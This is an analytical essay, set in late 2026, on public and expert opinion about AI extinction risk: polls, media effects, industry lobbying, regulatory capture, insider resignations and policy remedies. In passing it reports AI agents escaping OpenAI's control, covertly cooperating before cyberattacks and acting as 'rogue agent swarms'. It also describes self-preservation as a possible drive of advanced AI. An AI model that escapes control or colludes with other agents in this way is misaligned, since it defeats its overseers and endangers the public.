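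For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. A campaigner and a skeptic could each quote this survey accurately and give readers opposite impressions.

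Field's respondents tended toward one of two views. Some regard AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while others expect advanced AI to act on drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The first view was more common among people who knew little of the research on AI safety. One concept from that research is "instrumental convergence", the idea that having resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of the term or knew only the name. Field concludes that explaining such concepts should come first, but people's views could also affect how much they know, because those who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. The sample is small, and about 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field also attended.

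In these three surveys, many AI researchers say a catastrophe is possible and worth guarding against, but few call it their main worry. This is a weaker premise than the one campaigners often use, but it is enough to justify a warning, because even a 5% chance of extinction is far more than any safety regulator would accept. All three surveys predate the escapes of summer 2026, which may have changed some minds.

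### What the public knows, with and without a prompt

To find out whether people connect AI with extinction on their own, the Existential Risk Observatory asks them to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk, but not someone who writes only "technology". Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that awareness rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey in 2026.

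The group recruits 300 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. With a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the latest figure would be

1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 / 300) ≈ 5.4 percentage points.

The ten-point rise since December 2025 could then be anywhere from about three to 17 points, so chance alone probably does not explain it. But paid online participants are not a random sample, and they may well know more about AI than the general public. The Observatory calls its method rough and notes that some participants do not take the question seriously.

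The question also measures what comes to mind rather than what people know. Someone who has read a dozen articles on AI risk but thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change are more likely causes of extinction would count as unaware.

Pollsters who mention AI in the question usually get higher figures. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a poll that YouGov conducted for Yahoo News. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll by the magazine The Argument. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published after the summer's escapes, asked only about concern over a possible threat. The question in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* did not name AI.

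| What people were asked | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To name three likely causes of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | 300 US adults, 2026 | 34% mention AI |
| Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct (Jain) | 3,008 registered voters, May–June 2026 | 27% say it is |
| How likely AI is to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles) | 1,770 US adults, October 2025 | 53% say somewhat or very likely |
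| Whether they are concerned that "a technology" will end the human race (YouGov) | US adults, March 2026 | 41% are concerned |
| Whether they are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University) | US adults, September 2026 | 73% are concerned |

Two of these polls asked almost the same thing, whether AI was likely to destroy humanity, but the share who said yes was twice as high in one as in the other. Voters differ from adults in general, and an option such as "somewhat likely" invites people to agree without much thought. The 73% is unsurprising, because a person who puts the danger at one in a thousand can truthfully say they are "somewhat concerned" about it. None of these numbers is a reliable estimate of the share of Americans who expect AI to kill them.

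Still, they show that at least some of the public has heard of the danger. Awareness of it has also grown separately from general unease about AI. On the Observatory's question, awareness doubled between April 2023 and December 2025, while the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed. That share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and was 52% again in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026).

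However, the public may fear different risks from those researchers warn about. Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans worry more about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents acting on their own, and 33% said the reverse.

### Do the media pass the warnings on?

The Observatory's complaint about the press was reasonable in 2021 but is hard to defend now. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Within days Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. SmarterArticles notes that CBS, the BBC and the Guardian all covered the warning. Axios also covered the debate that week, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

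Axios points out that the warning changed meaning as it reached the public. Researchers can use "10%" as shorthand for deep uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Most readers understand it as they would an aircraft maker's admission that one in ten of its next planes might crash. The readers' interpretation seems to me the more sensible guide to policy, since deep uncertainty about whether a product will kill everyone is itself a reason to stop and check.

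Unlike the Observatory, O'Donovan and colleagues think the media give too much space to a few powerful people who make extreme promises and threats, and too little to the many researchers with ordinary worries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) also describes prominent coverage of existential risk since the launch of ChatGPT, but finds that very few people searched online for "AI extinction" afterward. This evidence suggests that the press passed on the warnings but most readers did not look into them.

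The Observatory tested how articles and videos about the danger affect people's views, in ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch participants each. Participants named likely causes of extinction and estimated the chance that AI would cause it within a century, both before and after reading an article or watching a video. Afterward, an average of 40% mentioned AI for the first time or ranked it higher, with results ranging from 26% to 64% across individual articles and videos. The average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles.

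This design cannot show how much of the change the article or video caused, because no comparison group answered the questions twice without seeing one. A participant who has just read about AI and extinction can easily guess what the researchers hope to hear. Answering the first set of questions may also have made some people think harder about AI. The Observatory did not check whether the effect lasted, though it cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects last. The tests also cannot show whether editors would publish the articles, or whether people would read them without being paid.

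Self-selection can distort such results even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the talk, the median estimate of existential risk afterward was 70%. People who choose to attend a talk about that book are unlikely to resemble the public.

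*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides a better test, with three online experiments that randomly assigned 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain to different groups. Some read five headlines and opening lines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the two experiments where participants rated AI's ability to cause an existential disaster on a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised the rating by about a quarter of a point. News stories can therefore persuade people, but the effect of a few headlines is modest.

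### From concern to pressure on governments

Believing that AI may end humanity seems to have remarkably little effect on what voters want from politicians. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Exactly a quarter of voters expected extinction and did not rank AI that high. That leaves about two percentage points who did both, or

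2 / 27 ≈ 7%

of those who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, the share who gave AI priority was about 4 / 73, or 5%. Rounding makes these figures approximate, but they suggest that convincing a voter of the danger barely changes the voter's priorities. The poll took place before the July incident.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organizations, asked which messages about AI might move people to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

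They suggest that expert warnings do not reach the public because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything they have experienced. Antinuclear campaigners of the 1980s had an advantage because the public had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many people remembered the bombing of their own cities.

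The test has limits. It ranks messages against one another, so one of the six themes had to come last even if all were persuasive. Nobody in the study signed a petition. The result may also be out of date, because it came nine months before AI agents escaped from OpenAI and gave people a concrete example. The Observatory attributes the latest rise in awareness to that summer's events and to faster progress in AI.

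A campaign about jobs and children could also succeed without producing the oversight its organizers want. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will create demand for wider controls on AI. But a legislator can satisfy worried parents with an age limit for chatbots, which would do nothing to stop a developer from losing control of an unreleased model. Another difficulty is that people in their focus groups who feared for their jobs rarely saw this as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

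Public support for oversight is broad, even though few people give it priority. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans would rather slow AI down than stop it. These results are much more encouraging for supporters of the FRONTIER Act than for supporters of a treaty that bans large training runs.

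In December 2025 Otto wrote for the Observatory that a majority for rules aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely. Otto added that people aware of the risk, and even some who are not, often support measures as strong as a government-mandated pause. Survey respondents give up nothing by supporting a pause, and politicians know this.

The issue may also become partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. There is still a large audience on both sides, but if the gap keeps growing, Republican legislators will have less reason to support bills like the SAFE AI Act, which need votes from both parties.

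Little evidence so far suggests that AI risk decides elections. The House Speaker was willing to leave AI until after the November elections, which suggests that he did not expect voters to punish the delay. Democrats then won control of the next Congress, but they might have won for many reasons other than the delay.

Lawmakers sometimes act on AI oversight without a mass movement. California and the European Union passed their laws while few voters ranked AI among their main concerns, and members of Congress introduced two bills within two days of OpenAI's disclosure in July. Experts and a few interested legislators were mainly responsible for these laws and bills. Broad but shallow public support helped by making the laws politically safe to vote for. Such support would probably not be enough to pass a law that the largest companies seriously opposed, because they can keep lobbying long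 after the public has turned to something else.

### The objection from present harms

Some critics think the Observatory's campaign would do harm even if it worked. In 2023 Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of an all-powerful AI encourages countries to race for it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also objected that this talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The critics add that biased software and false information are already hurting people and get less attention.

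*Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, disputes the editorial's dismissal of existential risk. Its title suggests that the larger a possible disaster is, the less evidence people should need before taking it seriously. This argument justifies studying the risk, but it does not address the worry that attention is limited.

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In general, reading existential headlines did not make people less concerned about those harms. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. In the second experiment, the existential headlines did lower people's rating of how serious immediate harms would be, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after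 correction for the number of tests. The third experiment was larger and found no such effect.

Other surveys suggest that immediate worries are hard to displace. Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI in late 2025. Job loss was the most common fear in every state, shared by 64% of respondents overall.

The experiments answer the objection only as it applies to readers' feelings a few minutes after seeing some headlines. Passing two laws is harder for a parliament than worrying about two things at once is for a person. The EU, for example, postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI but not those for the most capable models. Critics fear this outcome, although the main reason for the delay was late technical standards. The experiments did not test Nature's claim about a race between countries, which is harder to dismiss because American officials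 already cite Chinese competition as a reason not to slow down.

Institutions can be designed to avoid much of the conflict between addressing harms such as bias and preventing catastrophes. An examiner with a right to see a developer's records could look for both bias and dangerous capabilities. Legislators create the conflict when they write laws that cover only catastrophes, as California, New York and Illinois have done.

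### What Anthropic's staff expect and the public does not

Insiders and the public have different expectations of AI for the next few years. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, 1,334 employees and 10,980 members of the public answered mostly the same questions in August. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today, but 91% of the staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of American workers expected this of their own jobs.

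The survey had no question about extinction, so it cannot show whether the staff are more afraid than the public. Its results do suggest a plausible reason why so many people call extinction likely but rank AI below other issues. Someone who expects AI to do little of their own job by 2030 may accept that it could one day escape human control and still not see it as urgent. If so, campaigners would do better to explain how fast AI is improving than to repeat that it might kill everyone.

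Part of the difference comes from the kind of work people do. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public. A programmer and a nurse can therefore give very different forecasts for their own jobs and both be right. Among both Anthropic's staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups seem to reason about the economy in similar ways but have different experiences of AI.

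Anthropic's employees also have a stake in the company's success, which might make them overconfident about its products. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Stanford HAI reports a wider gap for a broader group of experts. Those experts expected generative AI to assist with 80% of American work hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%.

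## Experts with a stake in the industry they warn about

Many of the people who understand frontier AI best work for the companies building it and own shares in them. Others work at universities that accept the companies' money. When these experts warn that AI could kill everyone, the public and lawmakers have to judge how far the experts' interests shape the warning. Employees with valuable shares have reason to understate the danger, while companies may have reason to overstate it, because talk of how powerful their products are can attract customers and investors.

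### The 2023 statement

The best-known joint warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published on May 30, 2023. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such fears and to show how many others shared them. Of the first six signatories listed, three were professors (Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Dawn Song) and three led AI companies (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic). Hinton had left Google that month so that he could speak freely.

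On the day the statement was published, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the company heads were best placed to gain wealth and power from AI, and that the rules they had proposed would strengthen their position. Two weeks earlier, Altman had suggested to a Senate committee that the government license the most capable models, a requirement that an established company could meet more easily than a newcomer. Lazar and his coauthors also asked why signatories who thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone did not shut down their data centers.

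The companies usually answer that a rival would take the lead. That may be true, but a company that only wanted to keep selling would give the same answer. The statement also committed its corporate signatories to nothing, since it contained no deadline, promise or specific rule. Publicity is a poor explanation for some other signatures. The climate scientist Alan Robock and the former UN disarmament chief Angela Kane, for example, had no obvious stake in AI sales, though neither was an expert on AI.

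### How an industry captures its regulator

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or its rules come to serve the industry it regulates. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence brought it about. This excludes bad rules that officials devised on their own and good rules that a company requested. Regulators need the industry's technical knowledge, so contact between the two is weak evidence of capture.

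Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They most often named these channels of influence:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby and take part in formal rulemaking |
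| Academic capture | 10 | Companies influence the researchers and think tanks that advise officials |
| Information management | 9 | Companies control what officials learn |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to prestigious people in the industry |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence press coverage, which in turn influences officials |

The industry can also influence officials through hiring. Officials who hope for a job in the industry may go easy on it, and those who come from it may share its assumptions. But Britain's AI Security Institute could hardly have tested frontier models without recruiting from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

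People suspected in 2023 that big companies wanted strict rules to keep out competitors, which is the classic economic theory of regulatory capture. Most of the experts feared instead that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Later events fit the experts' view better. California's legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them, and the compute and revenue thresholds in American laws and bills spare small companies most of the burden.

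Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. Their opinions are nearly three years old, and Wei and colleagues chose some of the experts for convenience or through personal referrals. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that the danger of capture is greater in AI than in most industries because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes research that found 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles about large AI events. The companies' methods were similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles are good evidence that companies try to influence policy, but weaker evidence that they succeed.

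### Industry money in universities

Companies pay for less academic AI research than their critics often suggest. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry funded 0.6% of papers at leading AI conferences in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, large technology companies funded about 10% of all papers, or roughly one in six of the 61% that had any funding. Public and nonprofit bodies remained the main sponsors.

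These figures understate the companies' influence. Papers with Big Tech funding are cited more than other papers, and companies also support academics in ways that a count of grants misses, such as giving them computing power or access to models. A professor whose students hope to work at OpenAI may hesitate to criticize it even if they receive no money from it. The figures also end in 2022, before most of the AI boom. They do not support the claim that academics as a group depend on the industry, but lawmakers still have reason to ask who funds an individual professor's work.

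### Money in politics

OpenAI nearly doubled its spending on federal lobbying to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Google and Microsoft spent about $6.5 million and $5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years.

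OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). CAISI's budget for the whole year was at most $10 million. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

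Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the November elections. Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and some went to groups that don't have to name their donors.

Industry money funds both sides of the fight over AI regulation, although a campaigner quoted by POGO complained that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) describes two rival networks. OpenAI's president and investors in the company fund Leading the Future. Public First, which supports tighter regulation, received $1 million from Amodei, and Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, of which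 $21.3 million (42%) went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a candidate in New York City who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act as a legislator.

By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge's sources attribute this to public anger over data centers and jobs. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) finds that AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $250 million, about $170 million of it from crypto, and that most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

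*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI groups supported also lost. Public First called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but Public First is a rival network, and Republicans did badly that year for many reasons. Lobbying may be a better investment for a company, since it costs far less and few voters notice a change to the definition of a large developer.

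### The resignations and dismissals of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, resigned on September 8 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In a post on X, Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon considered the companies' safety work too weak for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. Coxon argued that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

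Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months and would have received shares after six. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Axios he had seen no case in which Anthropic compromised safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he warned about what competition would lead the company to do later.

The next day Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right and gave the estimate, described in the previous section, of a more than 10% chance of extinction. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have such a plan. Two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account.

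Within days, Amodei published the essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with it. Altman later clarified that pacing did not mean stopping (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*).

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) includes OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. On October 8 Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), which urged safety-minded employees to resign too. If many did, a company would find it harder to recruit. But the public would lose its best-informed witnesses inside the companies, and the people who remained would on average worry less about the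 danger. OpenAI's own teams noticed the first signs of the July incident, though the company did not act on them in time.

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. On October 9 OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

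Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the July incident. He considered talking to METR part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to ensure AI systems can be monitored. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

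Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers shared or which rule they broke. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work. In their letter, the researchers wrote that they feared the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety. This could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds, because other employees know no more about those grounds than the public does.

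### The reaction in public and in Washington

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about one million. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, write that the chief executives' calls for a slowdown increased the attention.

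Politicians from both parties responded within days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Solender reports that Ted Lieu, who had signed the 2023 statement and sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI to Democratic leaders. Mike Rogers, a Republican Senate candidate, said AI development had to slow down.

The people who controlled the agenda disagreed. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who was unwilling to act before the election, warned Congress to "not smother American innovation". President Trump called talk of AI destroying humanity a hoax and, in the same post, asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested rules that could bankrupt them. Vice President JD Vance told developers who thought they were building Frankenstein to stop rather than ask the government for regulation. The investor David Sacks told Amodei and Altman to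 slow down if they wished and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Otherwise, he would regard their warnings as another attempt at regulatory capture.

Sacks is right that each company is free to slow down, and Anthropic did so in November. But a company that slows down alone faces the public-good problem described earlier. The companies could agree to slow down together, although competitors that jointly restrict output risk breaking antitrust law. A government rule that bound them all would avoid both problems.

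In a September poll cited by Hashim and colleagues, 60% of voters thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. Quinnipiac found that most Americans distrust the companies' leaders, but people can distrust an executive and still believe a warning that seems to hurt the executive's own business. Although most voters believed the warnings, AI ranked 22nd among their concerns.

### Did the warnings matter, or the incidents?

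The incidents explain more of what Congress proposed than the warnings do, though the warnings explain more of the public attention. Lieu's bill and the FRONTIER Act reached the House within two days of OpenAI's disclosure in July. By August 18, members of Congress were demanding urgent action, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Bernie Sanders announced the bill to ban superintelligence several days before Coxon resigned. In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal, who had introduced their own bill a year earlier, demanded a vote and wrote that hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt.

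The incidents alone had not held Congress's attention. On September 4, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) described politicians as preoccupied with other things, even though news of another escape had come out that day. Coxon resigned four days later, and senators were soon competing to comment. Some of this new activity would have happened anyway, because the Senate had been in recess and was due back on September 14.

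Others had made Coxon's argument before. Lichtenberg counts at least four comparable resignations or joint warnings since 2023, several by more senior people. But public opinion had turned against data centers in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% of Americans opposed having one built nearby. The July incident had also given people a real example of AI agents escaping control, the kind of incident Coxon cited.

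Chance may also have played a part. In what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, which leads them to repeat it more. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 115 million views are no evidence that Coxon was more reliable than Sharma. Coxon's post and Hubinger's reply most likely spread because the incidents and the anger over data centers had already created an audience for them, though nobody can say how widely the same post would have spread in a summer without escapes.

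### A confession or an advertisement?

People tend to believe statements that hurt the speaker, and courts sometimes admit such statements as evidence for the same reason. How much a warning reveals depends on how much more often believers would issue it than people who do not believe it. Suppose that an observer initially thinks a speaker is as likely as not to believe in the danger. If 40% of executives who believed in it would warn the public, and 20% of those who did not would do so for the publicity, an executive who warns is sincere with a probability of

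0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20) ≈ 67%.

Few people resign and give up shares for a danger they do not believe in. If 5% of believing employees would do so, compared with 0.5% of the others, the probability that such a person is sincere is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005) ≈ 91%.

The percentages are invented, but the difference between the two cases is realistic, and it favors Coxon over the executives. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence is also hard to explain as advertising, since the company markets itself on safety.

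The advertising theory fits the executives better. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The day before the sale, more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement criticizing the risks the company was taking. The Center for AI Safety led that effort, three years after Amodei had signed the center's first statement. Investors had also heard Anthropic's own leaders warn of extinction, and the sale shows that these warnings did little to put them off. The company's fast-growing revenue would have attracted investors anyway, so the sale does not show that the warnings did.

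An executive can also be sincere and still benefit from the publicity. The rules a company supports are better evidence of how seriously it takes the danger. A developer that believed it might be building something lethal should want the government to be able to stop a model quickly, but the draft bill Anthropic circulated would have made that difficult.

A sincere warning can still be wrong. The employees who resign over extinction are bound to be among the most worried of the thousands at these companies, so their estimates are not typical. Coxon and Hubinger also worked for the same company and probably drew on much of the same evidence and conversation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts. Nobody can check an insider's estimate of the probability of extinction, so lawmakers can rely on it less than on facts that others can verify, such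 as what an agent did on a certain day.

### Remedies

Better whistleblower laws would help insiders report such facts. SB 53 would not protect Coxon's public post. It also would not protect Korbak's conversations with METR, because METR is a private body. Legislators could extend protection to reports made to approved outside evaluators. They could also forbid companies from threatening to take away people's shares for speaking out. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose vested shares if they criticized the company. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

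Money affects whether employees report wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, found that employees exposed 41% of fraud cases in health care, where federal law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of large penalties. At the top rate, a $1 million fine under SB 53 would earn a whistleblower $300,000, which is unlikely to persuade somebody who holds several million dollars in shares. Rewards would therefore work only alongside larger fines. They also suit clear violations better than dangers that break no law.

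Public funding would give lawmakers more experts who do not depend on the industry. The best evidence that sponsorship affects research conclusions comes from medicine, where a 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that industry-sponsored drug and device studies were about a third more likely to reach favorable conclusions. Nobody has shown an effect of that size in AI safety research.

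Independent researchers also need access to expensive computers. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot program in 2024 to share computing power with academics, but it relied partly on donations from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Universities cannot afford training runs as large as the developers', but they can study existing models for much less money if the law gives them access.

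Disclosing interests takes little effort, and the public should know whether a witness before Congress owns shares in a developer. Campaign Legal Center wants stronger disclosure rules for political donations. But disclosure alone can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough. Congress would do better to require disclosure and also bar shareholders from the most sensitive roles, such as leading an audit or advising on an emergency order.

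Citizens' assemblies would leave the final judgment to people with no stake in the industry beyond the one everyone has. Lazar and colleagues argued in 2023 that governments should first ask whether any democratic majority wants advanced AI systems built. In an assembly, a few dozen to a few hundred randomly chosen people hear evidence over several weekends and then vote on recommendations. Ireland convened 99 citizens to consider its abortion ban. In 2017, 64% of the members who voted supported allowing abortion for any reason, and in a referendum the next year 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban. The similar results suggest that a small group can reach a conclusion the wider public will accept.

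An assembly on AI would face a more technical question and depend more on its expert witnesses, so a company could influence the verdict by influencing the choice of witnesses. The organizers could let members call their own witnesses and require every witness to disclose their shareholdings and funding. Governments can also ignore the result. In 2019, France asked 150 citizens for climate proposals, and President Macron promised to submit the proposals unfiltered to parliament or the public, but the government later weakened or dropped many of them.
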